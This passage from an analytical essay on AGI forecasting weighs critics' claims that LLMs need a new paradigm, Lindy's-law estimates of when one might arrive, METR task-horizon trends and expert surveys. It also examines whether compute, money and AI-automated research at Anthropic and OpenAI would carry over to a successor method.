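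The model would still have read about law in pretraining. To rule out that source, the developer would have to remove legal texts and pay for another full pretraining run, which it might be able to afford only for a small model.

The experiment by Huan and colleagues gives only the numerator of such a fraction. Training in mathematics raised their model's coding score by 10.9 points, but they did not report the gain from the same amount of reinforcement learning on coding problems. If training on coding would have added 12 points, training in mathematics was nearly as effective, but if it would have added 40, training in mathematics produced only about a quarter as much improvement.

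## Whether general intelligence needs a new paradigm, and what that does to forecasts

A company can train a model separately in law, medicine and robotics and sell it, even if the model could never have learned any of these fields by itself. Critics of LLMs think this approach will stop making progress before it reaches AGI, because the models lack something that more training of the same kind cannot supply. AGI would then need a new paradigm, a family of methods with a different basic design. The critics disagree about what is missing. Sutton thinks it is learning from experience, while Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes each stress something else.

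### LeCun and models of the physical world

LeCun thinks AI systems need a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. A system can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions before it performs any of them. Suppose a robot has to move a cup 10 centimetres across a table. Its world model predicts that a gentle push will move the cup 4 centimetres, a firmer one 9 and a hard one 15, which would send it off the table. The robot chooses the firmer push, checks where the cup stopped and plans again.

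According to Brown University (2026), LeCun wants to train such systems on images, video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. He called the claim that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and said investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on it. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that understand physics and have a persistent memory. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, so LeCun too has a financial interest in whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence.

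LeCun was even blunter at a conference in 2026, where he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere, even though LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code.

In his talks, LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 10^14, bytes through the eyes. A large LLM learns from roughly the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But a byte of video may be much less informative than a byte of text, because most of what a child sees hardly changes from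 one second to the next. People blind from birth also develop general intelligence, so the quantity of visual data cannot be the most important factor.

V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, is better evidence for his view. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting a compressed description of the missing parts rather than every pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta reported that the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

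The best reply to LeCun is that developers no longer train these models only on text. Claude Fable 5.2's success with a simulated robot suggests that it has some use outside language, though a simulation is much tidier than a factory. If LLMs do need a world model, developers might be able to add one without starting again. It is also uncertain whether video would be enough. A panel of 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argued that an agent cannot learn how to act just by reading or passively watching video. The panel thought a body was enough for an agent to learn and test ideas about cause and effect, but not strictly necessary.

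### Marcus and symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are bad at applying a rule to arbitrary values, which ordinary programs do perfectly. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it typically answered 1110, because the part of the network that produced the last digit had only seen examples with a 0 there and had learned to always output 0. People who see the same examples usually guess that the rule is to copy the number. A one-line program that outputs x gets every number right, because x is a symbol that can stand for any of them.

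Marcus therefore wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he found support in a study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely at about ten discs, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. An ordinary program that follows the procedure solves large stacks as reliably as small ones.

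Small errors adding up could explain part of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 7 moves without a mistake about 99% of the time, but 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time. People would also make mistakes if they had to write out a thousand moves by hand. A model that can write and run a short program can solve the ten-disc puzzle easily.

Marcus replies that a neural network that writes and runs a program is already a hybrid of the kind he recommends. In July 2025 he argued that the success of models with such tools had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. If so, developers have already added part of the paradigm he wanted to LLMs, without replacing them. He may still be right that AI systems will have to rely much more on symbols. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

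### Byrnes and learning on the job

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks LLMs cannot keep learning the way people do. The people whose writing a model imitates in pretraining were learning as they worked, and the connections in their brains changed over weeks and years. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model whose weights are fixed after training would have to imitate the effects of all those changes without changing its weights.

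Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why he thinks in-context learning, the obvious solution to this problem, is not enough. In it, someone trains an LLM on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, whereas a person with the same books would make progress after some weeks or months.

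His reason is that some ideas can only be understood after others. A student can't understand eigenvectors, for example, before understanding matrix multiplication. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each one in a single pass through the network's layers. Suppose the network has 100 layers, so that the model can take 100 steps in succession, and a newcomer needs 10,000 steps to understand eigenvectors. Then the model can't come to understand them in one pass.

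One commenter replied that the model can write notes. Each time it writes a token, the result of the last layer goes back to the first, so writing 100 tokens gives a model with 100 layers 10,000 steps. Byrnes answered that the notes are only more text in the prompt. On each pass the model has to understand them from the beginning with the same weights, and notes on eigenvectors don't help a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. The commenter thought a model might learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its own early layers could process quickly, though the process would be messy and inefficient, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

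*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a more practical version of this reply. After each task, a model would write short notes to keep in its prompt and longer documentation to look up when needed. If the prompt has room for a million tokens and each task needs half of them, a model that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and shorten them. The essay also sketches an untested way to train models to write useful notes, by scoring how well a fresh copy does with them, including on unrelated tasks where it should ignore them.

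Notes do seem to help with simpler kinds of learning. A better memory greatly helped GPT-6 Astra with unfamiliar games, although working out the rules of a puzzle game is much easier than working out linear algebra. Simpler learning may be enough for many jobs. For example, an assistant can remember that a client wants invoices in German without learning a new concept. "When Memories Get Good" accepts that notes supply information, and that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next model.

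Even if Byrnes is right about notes, developers could still change the weights. One reader pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana on networks that turn a document directly into adjustments to a model's weights. Byrnes did not think such methods were what he calls "real" continual learning. He acknowledged that developers might build a continual learner by running ordinary training in a loop, but said the learning would then come from the loop and not from imitation. That is a fair point about the source of the ability, but it matters little to a forecaster, who wants to know only whether developers can add it.

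Byrnes also makes the larger claim that the brain uses a different and much better learning algorithm. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a similar structure throughout, and nobody knows how it works. Yet with this one design people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple algorithm of this kind, rather than an LLM, will lead to AGI. Sceptics ask why nobody has found such an algorithm after so much effort. Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. The brain does prove that general intelligence is possible without LLMs, but LLMs might still achieve it too, since two very different designs can do the same job.

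### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Many researchers share the critics' doubts. The AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, and the AGI chapter of its report says that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About 67% of those surveyed worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students.

The question covers every current approach, not just LLMs, although people often treat the result as a verdict on LLMs, as in The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Because the question mentions only scaling up, someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI after a few moderate changes, such as a better memory, could also have answered "unlikely". The 76% may therefore include both people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and people who think much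 smaller changes would be enough.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so the sample for each topic was smaller. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, the study of agents with bodies. If only 31% answered the AGI questions too, 76% of them would be about 112 of the 475 respondents.

The answers on reasoning give Marcus some support. Of those who chose that topic, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. However, 79% of the group said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they may have favored symbolic techniques more than other researchers do. Only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

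The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when developers had only begun to get large gains from reinforcement learning. The survey is good evidence that most of the researchers who answered doubted that scaling alone would work, but it is weaker evidence about today's models. Doubts about a method are also little help in predicting how soon someone will find a better one.

### Why a missing paradigm might not mean a long wait

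Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this last point the centre of his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never be AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. He asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need.

Alexander compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. All chatbots share a recent ancestor, and they descend, along with other methods, from the layered networks of the 1960s. AGI could branch off at any of several points. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not LLMs, while Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

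To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. One can derive his figures as follows. Suppose a paradigm has lasted t years and will last T years in all. If we are equally likely to be living at any point in its life, the fraction that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor will arrive within s years if T is at most t + s, which means that this fraction is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

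1 − t / (t + s) = s / (t + s)

The median wait for a new paradigm is as long as the current one has already lasted (s = t), and the chance reaches 25% after a third of that time (s = t/3). Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of a successor within three. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

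The same formula also gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer will take more than 27 years, which would be after 2053. The physicist J. Richard Gott became known for a similar calculation about the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. By this formula, there was an even chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. This one success is weak evidence for the formula, since a prediction with an even chance comes true half the time.

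### How far to trust the rule

The rule needs only one number, the age of the present paradigm, but people can choose that number in very different ways. Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to modern LLMs. If one applies the formula to five of them, starting from 2026, it gives these results:

| Last comparable change | Year | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
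| Chain of thought | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 75% |
| Chatbots trained on human preferences | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 60% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 40% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 27% |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 9% |

The critics would choose different rows of the table. If LLMs need only better memory, the gap may be no bigger than the one that chain of thought filled by having models write out their reasoning before they answer. Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs a learning algorithm unlike anything in the table, so even the last row might be too optimistic for him. We cannot use Alexander's formula to work out how big the gap is, which is what the critics and their opponents mostly disagree about.

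There is also little history to test the rule on. In 1977, ten years after the 1967 landmark, the rule would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1987. The next one on the list came in 2010. The rule gave a 23% chance of waiting at least those 33 years, so the delay does not refute it. But the list leaves out backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers that became popular in 1986, and including it would have cut the wait to nine years. A writer who picks landmarks after the fact can unintentionally make the rule look better or worse.

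The rule predicts when a new paradigm as important as the transformer will arrive, but that paradigm may not be enough for AGI. If only half of such paradigms would be enough, the 40% chance by 2032 falls to about 20%. The forecast must also allow time to develop the idea. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. With the same delay, a successor would have to appear by 2027 to produce AGI by 2032, and the formula puts the chance of that at 10%. With a two-year delay, the chance is 31%. Alexander expects a short delay because most of those five years went into making models bigger, and laboratories now have the computers to do that immediately.

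He also thinks that even if new ideas are getting harder to find, the growing number of researchers will at least make up for it, and will probably make the next paradigm arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts. This is plausible if the new researchers try different ideas, but much less so if nearly all of them work on LLMs.

### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

Alexander's second argument does not depend on dates. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, he argues, laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stopped, they would try the many alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and after a few months of confusion, progress would resume at the same rate from where LLMs left off. On this view, the best forecast comes from extending the trend for LLMs, even if LLMs themselves never reach AGI.

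Byrnes would reject this because he thinks we can learn almost nothing about a different algorithm from trends in LLMs. He guesses that a brain-like AGI could learn everything it needs on a single gaming graphics card. He also thinks it would go from looking irrelevant to being far more intelligent than people in at most about two years. If he is right, AGI could arrive suddenly even after LLM progress had slowed for years, and a forecaster who watched only LLMs would get no warning.

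Critics of Byrnes reply that a technology usually works badly before it works well. People would first build weak versions of the new algorithm, combine them with LLMs where that helped, and run them on enormous computers before anyone learned to run them on a small one. One commenter added that evolution improves things only in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful separately. Another replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that each worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is added.

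Which of the two comparisons fits depends on whether researchers will improve working systems or copy the brain from the parts they can see. So far the record favours gradual improvement, at least for changes of moderate size. For example, developers added reinforcement learning for reasoning, one of Alexander's landmarks, to existing LLMs. But all the recent changes happened within one paradigm, so they do not show what would happen if researchers abandoned it. Byrnes's view makes the date of AGI harder to predict in both directions, but does not imply that it will be late.

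### What this does to a forecast

A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that present methods are enough for AGI, and a 70% chance that they will produce it by 2032 if so. If they are not enough, she uses Alexander's 40% chance of a successor by 2032, and assumes that the successor is the right one and leads to AGI without delay. Her forecast is

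0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.475

or 47.5%. If she instead gives a new paradigm only a 5% chance of producing AGI by then, because she expects long delays or several missing ideas, the total falls to about 21%. These inputs are only for illustration. The next table adds a more optimistic forecaster, who gives present methods a 75% chance of being enough:

| Chance that present methods are enough | AGI by 2032 if a new paradigm has a 40% chance | AGI by 2032 if a new paradigm has a 5% chance |
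|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5% | 21% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 54% |

The optimist and the sceptic are only 15 points apart if a new paradigm would probably come quickly, but about 33 points apart if it would probably come slowly. Whether LLMs can reach AGI therefore matters for forecasts mainly when a replacement would take a long time, and people who argue about LLMs often say much less about how long a replacement would take.

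In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel thinks present models lack abilities that most jobs need, and he rejects the idea that companies are merely slow to adopt AI. He still expects AGI fairly soon, "in the next decade or two".

### Task lengths and expert forecasts

Forecasters who extend present trends often start with figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

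In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach that length in the middle of 2028. At the slower rate since 2019, it would do so around the end of 2029.

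Forecasting AGI from this trend line assumes that the trend will continue, either because present methods keep working on longer tasks or because whatever replaces them improves at a similar pace, as Alexander expects. The trend has survived several changes in how developers train LLMs, which supports this assumption. The forecast also assumes that the trend holds for other kinds of work. METR tests mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and a system that finishes half of the year-long programming projects it is given might still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job.

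*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with a good forecasting record, reported much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the skilled forecasters. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

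Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition, which required a system to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The hardest occupation for AI therefore determines the date. A trend in programming tasks could continue for years without producing a system that meets that standard.

We can't infer from the dates what the experts assumed about carry-over, because people can reach 2050 for different reasons. But needing one new paradigm would not by itself explain so late a date. By Alexander's rule, a successor to the transformer has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 73% chance by 2050. An expert who accepted the rule and still said 2050 would have to expect a long delay after the discovery, a change bigger than the transformer, or more than one missing idea, unless she thought present methods would get there but need decades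 for the last few occupations.

The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to move the experts' dates forward if they doubted that scores would rise this fast, but a much weaker one if they expected the scores to rise and doubted that the same methods would ever produce a system that learns a new job on its own.

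## Whether computing power, money and AI research tools carry over when methods do not

Even if AGI uses none of today's methods, including transformers and pretraining, practical machine learning could still hasten it by providing large computing clusters that a new method can use immediately. Its revenue, and the investment it attracts, could pay for the research. It could also produce AI systems that help people find the new method.

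### Clusters and money

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, or roughly a thousandfold every five years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in spring 2026. Epoch also expected one $500 billion data-centre project in the United States to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, although only 0.3 gigawatts were running. Investors are still eager to fund this growth. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the biggest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

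Companies can move chips from one project to another within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total. But the chips went to OpenAI's other models, so this is not evidence that they would suit a very different method.

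Computing power may not carry over to a new method. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in a 2020 essay that research ideas can win a "hardware lottery", succeeding because they suit the available chips and software and not because they are better. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, described the difficulty of running capsule networks, an alternative design that Geoffrey Hinton favoured. The chips and software of the time were very good at large matrix multiplications, but capsule networks needed other kinds of operations. A new method with the same problem could use the existing buildings and power supply, but it would need new chips.

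The clusters may also be worth less if the new method arrives late, because companies usually write off their servers after about five or six years. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI could learn everything on one gaming graphics card, nobody will need a cluster to run it, though researchers could still use one to search for the method. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a fair test of a new idea takes 100 of them for a week. The company could test 1,000 ideas a week, while a university group with 100 chips could test one. Sinick thought in 2013 that experiments were the way to learn how to build AGI, and large clusters make far more experiments possible.

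### An automated research intern

The company would still need people to think of 1,000 ideas a week and write the code to test them. AI systems already do some of this work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

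OpenAI reports that for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, AI agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total, so the figure does not show that agents do three times as much useful work as the staff.

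More relevant figures from OpenAI show that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, at least where an automated classifier could tell how the task had ended. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

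OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch's categories, which cover deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and reporting the results. Very little of the output was high-level planning. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A search for a new paradigm depends heavily on those decisions.

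### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this on internal records such as Slack messages. It used another scale from Epoch, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

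How much automation speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish its research 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since supervision takes time. As AI takes over the easy tasks, the ones it cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly limit how fast the research goes.

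### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic also tries to measure the progress itself, because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. The company reaches the threshold if it makes two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought its models had helped to sustain it.

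This finding did not last long. METR, whose staff had access to a private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, as Zinner also describes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A document from the day before says that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls that assessment uncertain.

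The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

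According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly.

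The size of the speed-up also depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster by comparison.

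In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their effect. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

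On this evidence, AI is likely speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, though probably by far less than twelvefold. But METR measured how quickly LLMs improve at well-defined tasks. If AGI needs a replacement for LLMs, someone could be working on the right one now without raising LLMs' scores on those tasks.

### Are tools for improving LLMs also good for replacing them?

Some of the help from AI research tools should carry over to other methods. An agent can fix a broken experiment or write the code for a data set whether or not the experiment involves a transformer. Suppose a researcher with an unusual idea spends 60% of her time on coding and running experiments and 40% on thinking. If agents make the first part ten times faster, she can test ideas 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if that part took no time, she could test them only 2.5 times as fast, so agents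 would have to do some of the thinking to help much more than that.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' two results and rejected both.

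Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both of these about a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. But expert graders who know a question well are harder to fool than overworked conference reviewers, and the result agrees with what the companies report about themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

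Engineering and research seem to be at quite different stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But in this test, someone else has already decided which question is worth researching.

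In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford asked 79 researchers to judge research proposals by people and by a language model without knowing which were which. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, all but about 200 were near-duplicates of others. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the proposals. The ratings of the model's ideas then fell much further than those of the human ideas. All of the proposals were about using LLMs better, and the model is now old, so these studies are only weak evidence about what alternatives to LLMs current models could suggest.

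AI systems can produce new results, and they do better when a program can check their ideas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. It also cut the training time of Google's own language models by about 1%. Software can also verify formal proofs in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated.

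A new paradigm is harder to score, because at first it may be worse than the old one. In 2014, the translation network with attention still did worse overall than the conventional program Moses. An automatic search that kept only the highest-scoring translator would have discarded attention, although a search that compared each network with its predecessor would have kept it. So the problem may be solvable, but someone has to decide which weak methods deserve more time, and benchmarks designed for LLMs don't help much with that.

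Two older searches were not tied to LLMs. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google began with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, changed the programs at random and kept the ones that learned small image tasks best. The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the usual way of training them. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer discover a reinforcement learning rule from the experience of many simulated agents. The rule beat the best human-designed ones on Atari games. This is the best evidence that machines can improve on human-written basic learning rules, and it concerns the kind of learning Sutton thinks will replace LLMs. But the computer searched within a framework that people had set up, and playing Atari games is far from AGI.

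### Whether the loop keeps going

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up again. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each generation also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5, or 9.6, months and the third about 7.7. At that rate, infinitely many generations would in theory fit into five years. If each generation takes 1.8 times as much work instead, the second takes 14.4 months and the third about 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI still helps.

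Genewein and colleagues note that real systems meet friction long before growth becomes infinite, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. A doubling of research speed does not show that the speed will keep rising, because a company that gives all its researchers good coding agents could double its speed once and then stay at the new rate. Successive estimates of the speedup can also wrongly suggest rapid acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists factors of at least 1.5, about 1.7 and about 1.9 from a period of about six weeks, but METR's figure was higher than the one before it because it included unreleased Anthropic models. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

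For someone who thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, the loop matters only if it produces an LLM good enough at research to help find their successor. The loop ends if LLMs stop improving before then. If they become that good, AGI could arrive well before Alexander's rule predicts, because the rule extrapolates from a time when people did this research without LLMs.

### Whether success crowds out the alternatives

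Success in practical machine learning may also hinder the search for a new method. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks and was then at Google, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by several years, probably five to ten. He argued that OpenAI had led the main laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that LLMs had taken up nearly all of the attention and effort, so hardly anyone tried anything else.

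The history of LLMs supports his worry about secrecy. Attention came from a university group in Montreal, residual connections from Microsoft and the transformer from Google, and OpenAI could build its GPT models from these parts because their inventors had published them. Today Anthropic says it removed evidence from METR's report because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Such secrecy mainly slows rival makers of LLMs, but it may also deprive people with other approaches of something useful. Not all laboratories have stopped publishing, since DeepSeek released the method behind its reasoning model in 2025.

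There is less good evidence on how researchers divide their effort. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos studied the topics of papers posted online. They found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. This fits the crowding-out argument, but the study predates ChatGPT and concerns deep learning in general more than LLMs.

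A falling share would also not prove Chollet right. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI and 200 of them, or 20%, study alternatives to the leading method. If the leading method's success attracts 9,000 more people and the share falls to 4%, the number studying alternatives still doubles to 400. They may each find it harder to get noticed, but they also have better chips and coding agents. To test Chollet's claim, someone would have to count the people and computing power behind each approach over time. Even then, his figure of five to ten years would remain a guess, since nobody can observe how AI research would have gone without OpenAI.

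Investors have also funded some of the alternatives. LeCun's company raised more than a billion dollars, a large sum for a new laboratory but only about 0.2% of the $500 billion planned for the data-centre project. Investors might never have backed the company if LLMs had not led them to think AGI was worth betting on.

Chollet changed his view of what the large laboratories could do. He had accused OpenAI of holding the field back, but in December 2024 its o3 model scored 75.7% on his original benchmark within the cost limit, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. He called this a surprising and important advance, and said that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to that score. He did not think o3 was AGI. The following month he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that solve a problem.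 He therefore still seemed to think that AGI needed something beyond LLMs.
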